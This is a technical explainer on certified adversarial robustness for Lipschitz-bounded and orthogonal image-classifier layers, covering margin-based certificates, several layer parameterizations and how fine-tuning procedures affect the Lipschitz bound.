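# Whether Lipschitz and orthogonal layer parameterizations keep certified robustness through fine-tuning

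## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what does fine-tuning change?

A Lipschitz-bounded neural network has a known upper limit on how far its output can move when its input moves by a given distance. In image classification, where researchers have mostly studied these networks, this limit can be used to prove that sufficiently small changes to an image cannot alter the class the network assigns to it. In many such networks, the limit comes from a parameterization, a fixed formula inside the layer that turns freely trainable numbers into weights that keep the layer within a set limit. Orthogonal layers are the strictest version, since their weight matrices preserve the length of every vector.

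Engineers often fine-tune a trained network, meaning they train it further on new data. This changes the weights the proof relied on.

### Adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x contains 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The network computes a list of scores F(x), one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

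Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network put it in a chosen wrong class. Their search was approximate, but it found a barely visible change for every network and image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065. Random noise does much less damage. When heavy noise made handwritten digits barely legible to people, networks still classified about half of them correctly, while far smaller changes aimed at a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero.

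Testing with random noise therefore reveals little about the worst case, and a defence has to cover every perturbation up to some size. These perturbations are usually defined by a Euclidean ball of radius ε around the image, which contains all inputs x + δ for which ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is at most ε. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, report results at ε = 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or roughly 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. At the smallest radius, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step. The ball excludes many changes that people would also consider harmless, such as a slight rotation. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*,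 accept this limitation and defend robustness within such balls as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses.

### The Lipschitz constant and the product rule

A function F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number for which this holds, or equivalently the largest factor by which F can stretch a distance. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on that constant, and L stands for such a bound from here on. For a linear layer, which computes Wx + b, the constant under Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of W, called its spectral norm. The term b has no effect because it shifts all outputs equally. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

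Constants multiply when layers follow one another. If g stretches distances by at most L₁ and f by at most L₂, then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating this step through the whole network bounds its Lipschitz constant by the product of the layers' constants. If every layer's constant is at most 1, the network's is too, which makes it 1-Lipschitz.

Ordinary feed-forward networks also have finite Lipschitz constants (attention layers are an exception), but their exact values are unknown. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and that the product of the layers' constants is easy to compute but often too large for a meaningful certificate. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured how loose such a bound can be. For a small network with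 ordinary training, their computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. For the same architecture trained with a loss function that included the bound, the ratio was 1.42. The product bound is therefore loose mainly for networks whose training ignored it.

### From margin to radius

The margin M of a prediction is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. The certificate theorem says that if L bounds the Lipschitz constant of F, no perturbation shorter than

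r = M / (√2 · L)

can change the predicted class. This r is the certified radius.

To prove this, let y be the predicted class, j any other class, and d = F(x + δ) − F(x) the change in the scores. By the definition of L, ‖d‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖. The lead of y over j changes by d_y − d_j, which is the inner product of d with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2 · ‖d‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The lead was at least M before the perturbation, so it stays positive whenever ‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L). This holds for every j, so class y keeps the highest score.

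The factor √2 comes from the worst case for a fixed amount of change in the scores, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. For other distance measures, the theorem has the same form with a different constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) both give the general version.

If a network with a bound of L = 1 has top two scores of 2.1 and 1.3 on an image, the margin is 0.8 and the radius is 0.8 / 1.414, or about 0.57. That is above all three budgets that Lai and colleagues use. With L = 10, the same scores would give a radius of 0.057, below all three.

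A margin is little evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is also known. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both its margins and its Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any decision. Brau and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer classifier, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the theorem, this network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

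### Stable is not the same as correct

The theorem does not depend on the true label, so a certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate proves that it will classify every image in the ball as a dog. A network that returned the same scores for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method would move towards such constant functions if a user demanded an extremely large radius.

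The margin is one class's score minus the highest other score, but papers differ on which class they start from. Brau and colleagues use the predicted class, so the margin is never negative and the radius describes only stability. Tsuzuku and colleagues and Lai and colleagues use the true class, so the margin is negative when the network is wrong, and Lai and colleagues then set the radius to zero. The two conventions agree wherever the network is correct. The true label is unknown in deployment, so only the predicted-class version can be used there.

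### Two kinds of accuracy

Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly everywhere in the ball of radius ε around them. Each certified input comes with a proof, so none is a false positive, but the formula misses some robust inputs. L describes the network's steepest slope anywhere, and the network may be much flatter near a given image, so a prediction without a certificate at ε may still be stable within that radius.

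Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, which is a search for a harmful perturbation within the ball. It is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but a failed one leaves open that a better attack would succeed. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that attacks are used because checking the whole ball is in general computationally intractable. Mangal and colleagues add that the figure depends on the best attacks available when it was measured. For example, Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that several defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference turned out to be inadequate soon after their acceptance.

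A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on a network with orthogonal layers whose accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 81.1 percent. At ε = 36/255, its certified accuracy was 69.9 percent and its accuracy under attack was 76.1 percent. At 72/255 the figures were 55.3 and 69.7 percent, and at 108/255 they were 40.4 and 62.6 percent. The gap grows from about 6 points to about 22, but these figures alone do not show how much of it comes from a loose certificate and how much from an imperfect attack. So a drop in certified accuracy after fine-tuning need not mean an equal drop in true robustness.

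Both figures also depend on the test images, so a network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not indicate how well it would perform on medical scans.

### Adversarial training

The main alternative to a built-in bound is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already perturbed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

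minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and y for the true label. For the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent. This attack moves the image a small step in a direction that raises the loss, pulls it back into the allowed region if it has strayed outside, and repeats. The optimizer then updates the weights on the perturbed images. If anyone could solve the inner problem exactly, a small loss would amount to a guarantee. In practice the attack only approximates the maximum, so training minimizes an underestimate of the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues observe, and the result has no proof attached. A separate verification program can sometimes supply a proof afterwards, at a price. Mangal and colleagues cite a small adversarially trained network for which the best such tools needed up to five minutes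 per image and still left at least a fifth of the images undecided.

The difference matters for fine-tuning because an adversarially trained network has an ordinary architecture. Its robustness depends entirely on the values of its weights, and nothing in the architecture prevents further training from changing them in ways that reduce robustness.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the network they change. Full fine-tuning updates the weights of every layer. A variant that needs less compute freezes the early layers and trains only the last few. Linear probing trains only a new last layer, which is usually necessary anyway because the new task has different classes. Low-rank adapters, usually LoRA, freeze a weight matrix W and add the product of two thin trainable matrices B and A, so the layer computes (W + BA)x.

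Researchers who verify networks have treated changes to only the last layer as the typical case. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) has a special algorithm for this case that reuses all the work done on the unchanged layers, and *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) lists fine-tuning and transfer learning among the practical changes that affect only the last layer. Even then, the scores change, and the old proof of the final result no longer holds. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) reports mixed results after retraining. A digit classifier kept its proven robustness, largely because the retraining data included examples drawn from the old certificates. A network from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu lost one of its proven properties, and the method had to modify the network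 to restore it.

Every certified radius is thus out of date as soon as the weights change, including the radii of a network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction. Recomputing them takes little compute for Lipschitz-bounded networks. If the Lipschitz bound L may have changed, it needs to be recalculated only once for all inputs, and each radius then takes one forward pass, which the prediction needs anyway. Randomized smoothing lacks this advantage because it certifies by a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes certifying a modified network from scratch as potentially prohibitive.

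The question of whether robustness survives fine-tuning therefore has two parts. The first is whether the bound L still holds for the new weights. The second is whether certified accuracy on the new data is still high, which requires correct predictions with large margins as well as a valid bound.

The earlier example can go wrong in either way. If fine-tuning leaves L at 1 but moves the two top scores from 2.1 and 1.3 to 1.7 and 1.6, the theorem still applies, but the radius falls to 0.07, below the smallest of the usual budgets. If instead the scores stay at 2.1 and 1.3 but L rises to 3 and the software still divides by 1, it will report a radius of 0.57 when the theorem supports only 0.19. A perturbation of length 0.3 may well change the prediction.

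## How can a layer stay 1-Lipschitz for every value of its parameters?

Fine-tuning a network built from ordinary layers can raise its Lipschitz bound unnoticed. A parameterization can prevent this by having the optimizer update a matrix of free parameters θ instead of the weight matrix W. In each forward pass, the layer computes W = Φ(θ) with a fixed formula Φ and outputs Wx + b. If Φ(θ) has a spectral norm of at most 1 for every θ, the layer is always 1-Lipschitz.

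### Why no training step can break the bound

A step of gradient descent replaces θ by

θ_new = θ − η · G,

where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. Whatever η and G are, θ_new is another matrix of real numbers, and Φ turns every such matrix into a weight matrix of spectral norm at most 1. The same holds after the next step, and after every later one. The argument makes no use of the images, the labels, the loss function or the learning rate, so it covers fine-tuning on a new dataset as fully as the original training. It also covers weight decay and optimizers such as Adam, since these only change the rule for picking the next θ.

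Brau and colleagues' definition of a parameterized layer requires the 1-Lipschitz property to hold for every θ. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, call a parameterization direct when its free parameters can take any real values, which makes training an unconstrained optimization problem. Other approaches put the constraint in a penalty term or a special optimizer instead of in the layer, so they depend on how the next person trains the network.

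The parameterization guarantees the Lipschitz bound but not accuracy. A learning rate that is a thousand times too high can leave a network no more accurate than random guessing, though still 1-Lipschitz. The guarantee also assumes that the optimizer updates θ and that Φ then computes W from it. It no longer applies if someone computes W once, discards Φ and trains W directly.

### Rescaling the weights

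The simplest map divides a matrix by its own spectral norm:

Φ(θ) = θ / ‖θ‖₂.

Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix θ by its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. This makes the largest singular value exactly 1 and leaves the others at most 1. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62, and dividing by the larger one gives 1 and about 0.38. Software usually estimates the spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by θᵀθ until it lines up with the direction that θ stretches most. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, criticize spectral normalization because the division can make the smaller singular values vanishingly small.

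Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid estimating the spectral norm at all. Their method, AOL, gives each column of the parameter matrix P its own scaling factor. It computes W = PD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

D_ii = 1 / √s_i, with s_i = Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij.

If column i of P is zero, D_ii is set to 0 by convention. For any symmetric matrix M and vector w, the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b² gives wᵀMw ≤ Σ_i (Σ_j |M_ij|) w_i². Setting M = PᵀP and w = Dv, for a vector v of length 1, gives ‖PDv‖² ≤ Σ_i s_i · v_i² / s_i = Σ_i v_i² = 1, so W has a spectral norm of at most 1.

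For the same example matrix, PᵀP has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which sum to 2 and 3. AOL therefore divides the columns of P by √2 and √3, and the resulting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41. In general, the singular values are at most 1. They all equal 1 when the columns of P are non-zero and orthogonal to one another, because PᵀP is then diagonal and the scaling gives each column length 1.

AOL networks tend towards such matrices during training. Prach and Lampert explain that other matrices produce outputs with a smaller range, which makes it harder to reach a low loss. Araujo, Havens and colleagues proved in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) that among all diagonal scalings that this kind of row-sum argument can justify, AOL's brings the weight matrix closest to orthogonal. But AOL doesn't enforce orthogonality, so fine-tuning could move a layer away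 from it, though the layer's spectral norm would still be at most 1.

### Making the weights orthogonal

Other maps produce matrices whose singular values all equal 1. Björck iteration starts from A₀ = θ and repeats

A_{k+1} = A_k (I + ½(I − A_kᵀA_k)).

Each pass of Björck iteration replaces every singular value σ by σ(3 − σ²)/2 and leaves the singular directions unchanged. A singular value of 1 stays the same, and smaller positive values increase towards 1. After spectral normalization, the example matrix had singular values of 1 and 0.38. Successive passes raise the 0.38 to 0.55, 0.74, 0.91, 0.99 and then 0.9997. The limit is the orthogonal matrix closest to θ. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, found that about 15 passes usually give a close approximation. To save computation, they used two or three passes per forward pass during most of training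 and 15 or more at the end. If θ has a singular value of 0, it stays at 0, so the result is not orthogonal, though its norm is still at most 1.

The Cayley transform reaches an orthogonal matrix in closed form. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which means that Aᵀ = −A. Any square θ yields one through A = θ − θᵀ. The weight is then

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Q is orthogonal because Aᵀ = −A, so QᵀQ equals (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which simplifies to I since I + A and I − A commute. The inverse of I + A always exists because the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are purely imaginary, so those of I + A have the form 1 + iμ and are never zero.

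A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what a training step does. Let A have rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), so that a single number a determines the weight. The formula gives Q the rows

(1 − a², −2a) / (1 + a²) and (2a, 1 − a²) / (1 + a²),

which is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). At a = 0.5 the rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. Suppose that the gradient with respect to a is −4 and the learning rate is 0.1, so the step moves a to 0.9. The rows become about (0.105, −0.994) and (0.994, 0.105), a rotation by about 84 degrees. The layer now computes a quite different function, but a rotation changes no lengths, so its spectral norm is 1 before and after the step. If the optimizer had instead added 0.4 directly to the top-left entry of the original matrix, the spectral norm would have risen to about 1.33.

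The Cayley transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. In the example, the angle approaches 180 degrees as a grows without limit but never reaches it, because a half-turn has eigenvalues of −1 and the Cayley transform of a skew-symmetric matrix never does. Trockman and Kolter note that multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones would reach the missing matrices, but they found no improvement from doing so. The missing matrices restrict which functions a layer can learn in fine-tuning but do not affect the bound.

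For layers with different numbers of inputs and outputs, a rectangular version of the Cayley transform splits the parameters into a square block X and a block Y with the remaining rows. It sets Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY and stacks (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) on top of −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives the procedure step by step. The columns of the result are orthonormal, so a layer with at least as many outputs as inputs preserves the length of every input vector. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs uses the transpose, which discards some directions and so can shorten vectors but never lengthen them. Its non-zero singular values are still all 1.

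The matrix exponential is another way to turn a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. For the 2 by 2 matrix above, it is a rotation by a radians. Singla and Feizi (2021) built the convolutional layer SOC on this fact in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*. A computer can sum only finitely many terms of the series, so the result is orthogonal only up to a small error. Singla and Feizi proved that the spectral norm of this error is at most ‖A‖₂^k / k! after k terms, and they normalize A first to keep ‖A‖₂ small.

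### Layers with a built-in activation

Araujo and colleagues showed that several of these constructions follow from one condition. If T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and WᵀW ⪯ T, meaning vᵀWᵀWv ≤ vᵀTv for every vector v, then the layer WT^(−1/2)x + b is 1-Lipschitz. Spectral normalization takes T = ‖W‖₂² · I, AOL puts its row sums on the diagonal of T, and an orthogonal layer has WᵀW = T = I.

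The same condition also gives a layer with a residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output:

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another activation whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. To see why h is 1-Lipschitz, let the input change by Δx. The input to σ then changes by Δu = WᵀΔx, and its output changes by some Δv. Because the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, Δv_i² ≤ Δu_iΔv_i for every i. Expanding the square gives

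‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ_i Δu_iΔv_i / T_ii + 4‖WT⁻¹Δv‖².

By the condition on T, the last term is at most 4 Σ_i Δv_i² / T_ii, and the middle term subtracts at least that much. So ‖Δh‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖.

The SLL layer of Araujo and colleagues uses this residual form with

T_ii = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij · q_j / q_i,

where the q_i are positive numbers that the optimizer trains along with W. Setting them all to 1 recovers AOL's row sums, and letting them vary gives the layer more freedom. In the smallest case W is a single number w, b is 0 and T = w². The layer then computes −|x| for every positive w and |x| for every negative w. A training step from w = 0.01 to w = 100 leaves the output exactly as it was, with a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at the fold.

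SLL is not linear, so its singular values are those of its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives at a given input. These singular values are at most 1. If the columns of W are orthonormal and the q_i are equal, the Jacobian of an SLL layer with ReLU is a reflection at almost every input, so all its singular values are 1.

The sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester places the activation between two matrices:

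h(x) = √2 · AᵀΨσ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

A rectangular Cayley transform produces matrices A and B that satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Ψ is a diagonal matrix with entries e^(d_i), which stay positive whatever value the optimizer gives d_i. Without the activation, the layer reduces to the matrix 2AᵀB. The singular values of A and B pair up as cos t and sin t for the same angles t, so those of 2AᵀB are 2·cos t·sin t = sin 2t, which is never above 1. Wang and Manchester proved that every linear 1-Lipschitz layer can take this form, so the parameterization allows singular values below 1 as well as equal to 1.

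They also used the same construction to parameterize a standard feed-forward network with a chosen Lipschitz bound for the whole network. Neighbouring layers then share free parameters, and a weight matrix can have a spectral norm above 1 while the network keeps its bound. The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the guaranteed bound.

### Extending the maps to convolutions

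Image classifiers consist mainly of convolutional layers, which slide a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image. A convolution is a linear map, so it corresponds to a matrix, which has 65,536 rows and as many columns for 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid. Constraining the kernel as if it were this whole matrix does not guarantee that the layer is 1-Lipschitz. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.6, 0.8) has Euclidean norm 1 as a single row of weights, but the convolution multiplies a constant signal by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 because the positions that the kernel covers overlap.

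One solution uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and, suitably scaled, preserves lengths. If the convolution wraps around the edges of the image, it acts on each frequency separately, through a matrix with one row and one column per channel. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has a spectral norm of at most 1. Trockman and Kolter therefore apply the Cayley transform to each frequency's matrix. In the example above, they would transform 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of one matrix with 65,536 rows. They tested their layers on random inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, before and after training. For layers that should preserve lengths, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001.

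The matrix inverse in this method rules out convolutions that skip positions, so Trockman and Kolter shrink the image by rearranging each 2 by 2 patch of pixels into extra channels. The number of frequencies depends on the image size, so matrices stored for one size don't fit another. Fine-tuning on larger images therefore requires evaluating Φ again, which gives orthogonal matrices at the new size too.

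Kernel methods constrain the convolution in the image domain. For SOC, Singla and Feizi proved that flipping a kernel horizontally and vertically and swapping its input and output channels transposes the convolution's matrix. Subtracting the transformed kernel from the original therefore gives a skew-symmetric convolution. The layer then applies the exponential series of this convolution to the image, using one more convolution for each additional term. BCOP, the method of *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), builds a k by k kernel from 2k − 1 matrices made orthogonal by Björck iteration. AOL computes one scaling factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself, and the amount of computation does not depend on the image size.

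These choices affect how much computation each prediction takes. Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, point out that a network with fixed weights can evaluate Φ once and store the result, so each prediction then needs only the operations on the image. The table lists these operations for one convolutional layer.

| Method | Singular values | Work on the image at prediction time |
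|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | largest exactly 1, others at most 1 | one ordinary convolution |
| Björck iteration (BCOP) | exactly 1, up to iteration error | one ordinary convolution |
| Cayley transform | exactly 1 | one Fourier transform, one small matrix product per frequency, one inverse transform |
| Exponential (SOC) | exactly 1, up to truncation error | several convolutions, up to about 12 |
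| AOL | at most 1 | one ordinary convolution |
| SLL | at most 1 | two convolutions and an activation |
| Sandwich layer | at most 1 | two Fourier transforms, two inverse transforms, matrix products and an activation |

Unlike the other layers, SOC is usually implemented without forming a final kernel that could be stored. *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a software library of such layers, shows that the series can be multiplied out once into a larger kernel. The speedup is limited in practice because convolution software works best with small kernels.

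Training takes more computation because Φ and its gradient must be computed at every step. Prach and colleagues calculate that for most of these methods, the computation for Φ grows with the cube of the number of channels, while the computation for an ordinary convolution grows with the square. For the Cayley transform, it also grows with the image size. Fine-tuning every layer of such a network requires the same extra computation at each step, though usually for fewer steps than the original training.

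Certification stays fast because the bound is known in advance. Certifying the largest SLL network of Araujo and colleagues on the validation set of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, took 8 seconds on four GPUs. A method that computes a separate local bound around each image took 41 minutes.

### What orthogonality adds

Even when every layer has a norm bound of 1, the product rule can overstate the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, one layer might multiply its first input by 1 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 1, so the product rule gives a bound of 1. But the layers preserve different inputs, so together they multiply both by 0.1, and every certificate that uses the bound of 1 is ten times smaller than it could be. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, and a product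 of square orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the product rule is exact for the linear parts of a network built from them.

A square orthogonal weight matrix also preserves the length of the gradient during training. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each linear layer's weight matrix. If each of 20 layers shrinks the gradient by 10 percent, about 12 percent of it reaches the first layer. Singla and Feizi describe how this makes the layers nearest the input slow and difficult to train. Full fine-tuning would have the same problem, because it has to update those layers too. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* explains that an orthogonal layer with more outputs than inputs preserves the length of the signal going forwards but not always that of the gradient going backwards, while one with fewer outputs preserves the gradient's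 length but not always the signal's.

Requiring all singular values to be 1 does not stop a network from computing an important class of functions. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with norm-bounded weights has a gradient of length 1 at almost every input, its weight matrices can be replaced by ones whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function. Certification favours these functions because a classifier with such a score gets the largest margin that a 1-Lipschitz function can give.

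Orthogonal layers had a small practical advantage in the networks that Trockman and Kolter tested. In a modest convolutional network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, the steepest slope they found near test images was about 0.74 with Cayley layers and about 0.72 with spectrally normalized convolutions, although the second network also had orthogonal fully connected layers. These figures are lower limits because a search can miss steeper slopes. Several methods also performed similarly once Trockman and Kolter had adjusted the overall bound. They suggested that controlling the Lipschitz constant may matter more than orthogonality itself, and that orthogonal layers may only show their full benefit in deeper networks.

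### Activations that sort

ReLU never invalidates a certificate, but no gradient passes back through the positions it sets to zero. Anil and colleagues studied networks whose weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1 and whose activations are elementwise, non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz. They proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. A ReLU network of this kind therefore cannot represent even |x|, whose gradient has length 1 everywhere except at 0.

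"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" proposed GroupSort, an activation that splits a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the numbers within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Sorting keeps every value and only changes the order, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every gradient.

The function |x| shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. A first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), and MaxMin sorts the pair into (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2). A last layer with weights (−1/√2, 1/√2) then gives |x|. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1. With ReLU in place of MaxMin, the natural construction adds the positive parts of x and −x, and under the same norm limits it gives only |x|/2, which halves the margin and therefore the certified radius.

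GroupSort and MaxMin have no trainable parameters, so fine-tuning cannot change them. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with norm-bounded weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function that outputs a single number. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses a different measure of distance and does not immediately extend to Euclidean distance.

Residual layers such as SLL avoid ReLU's limitation in another way, as in the one-number example above, which computes |x| with ReLU. GroupSort cannot replace ReLU inside an SLL layer, because the proof of SLL's bound requires each output of the activation to depend only on its own input. GroupSort can be used between layers, though, and Prach and colleagues got better results in preliminary experiments when they alternated SLL layers with MaxMin.

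### What the certificate needs

The certificate theorem uses only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so the proof holds whether a layer's singular values are all 1 or range from 1 down to 0.01. If fine-tuning makes an AOL layer less orthogonal, radii computed with L = 1 are still correct, though they may be smaller.

The theorem also requires every other part of the network to meet the bound. A plain residual connection, which computes x + f(x), has a bound of 2 even when f is 1-Lipschitz, and ten of them in a row have a bound of 1,024. Trockman and Kolter instead use αf(x) + (1 − α)x, where α is the sigmoid of a free parameter and so always lies between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is therefore 1-Lipschitz for every value of that parameter. They left out batch normalization, which rescales its inputs using statistics of the training data, because that rescaling can increase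 the Lipschitz constant. To give the whole network a bound of L instead of 1, they multiply the output of each of its m layers by L^(1/m).

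## Which fine-tuning procedures keep the bound, and which break it?

Parameterized layers keep their norm limit through fine-tuning because the limit is part of the forward pass. Brau and colleagues sort methods for building 1-Lipschitz networks by whether the constraint acts in the loss function, the forward pass or the optimizer. The difference matters little in the first training run, when one team controls all three. But fine-tuning is often done by someone else, who receives the weights and the forward pass and writes a new training script with a new loss and a standard optimizer. A constraint in the loss or the optimizer is then missing unless the new script includes it.

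### Constraints in the loss

Parseval networks train ordinary weight matrices and add a penalty to the loss for each matrix W:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the penalty is zero exactly when W has orthonormal columns. A gradient step on this penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both equal to ½, is the same as one pass of Björck iteration, so the penalty alone would pull the singular values to 1. But the optimizer also lowers the task loss, and the weights settle where the gradients of the penalty and the task loss cancel.

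Suppose a layer is a single number w, with β = ½, and the task loss has a slope of −0.1, so increasing w lowers the loss. The slopes of the penalty and the loss cancel where w(w² − 1) = 0.1, at w ≈ 1.047. Twenty such layers stacked have a Lipschitz bound of about 2.5. Brau and colleagues therefore describe the result as close to orthogonal but without a strict limit on the Lipschitz constant. After fine-tuning with the penalty, the bound has to be measured. Fine-tuning without the penalty removes the only term that kept the weights near the orthogonal matrices.

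GloRo, a training method for certifiable networks, lets the bound differ from 1 and measures it. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, describe how it works. At each training step, the software estimates every layer's spectral norm with the power method and multiplies the results into a bound K for the network up to its last layer. If w_i is the last layer's weight vector for class i, then

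K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K

limits how fast the lead of class j over class i can change. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the largest value of F_i(x) + ε · K_ji over all classes i other than the predicted class j. This score exceeds F_j(x) exactly when the formula cannot rule out that another class overtakes j within distance ε. The loss counts the artificial class as a wrong answer, so training has to widen the margins or lower K.

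The same paper introduces LiResNet, an architecture designed to make K easy to measure. Its blocks compute x + Conv(x), with the activation placed after the sum. Each block is then a single convolution, whose kernel is that of Conv with 1 added at the centre for each channel, and the power method can measure its Lipschitz constant directly. The usual estimate for a residual block adds 1 to the bound of its branch, which can be far too high. For example, if Conv multiplies its input by −0.5, the block halves every vector, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, but the usual estimate is 1.5.

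Anyone who fine-tunes such a network can recompute K afterwards, but whether K is small depends on the new loss. Fine-tuning with the GloRo loss on the new data keeps penalizing a large K, whereas nothing in ordinary cross-entropy training stops K from growing. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured a very loose bound in a network trained from scratch in the ordinary way, but fine-tuning starts from a tight bound, so a short run may loosen it less. Separately, the power method can underestimate a norm.

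### Constraints in the optimizer

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train orthogonal matrices directly, with no Φ between the trainable numbers and the weights. Their matrix X starts out orthogonal, and each step of the optimizer replaces it with another orthogonal matrix. Given the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to X, the optimizer first computes

grad = G − X · sym(XᵀG), where sym(A) = (A + Aᵀ)/2,

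which removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink vectors. It then updates

X_new = X · exp(−(η/2) · skew(Xᵀ · grad)), where skew(A) = (A − Aᵀ)/2.

Since skew(A) is skew-symmetric, its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

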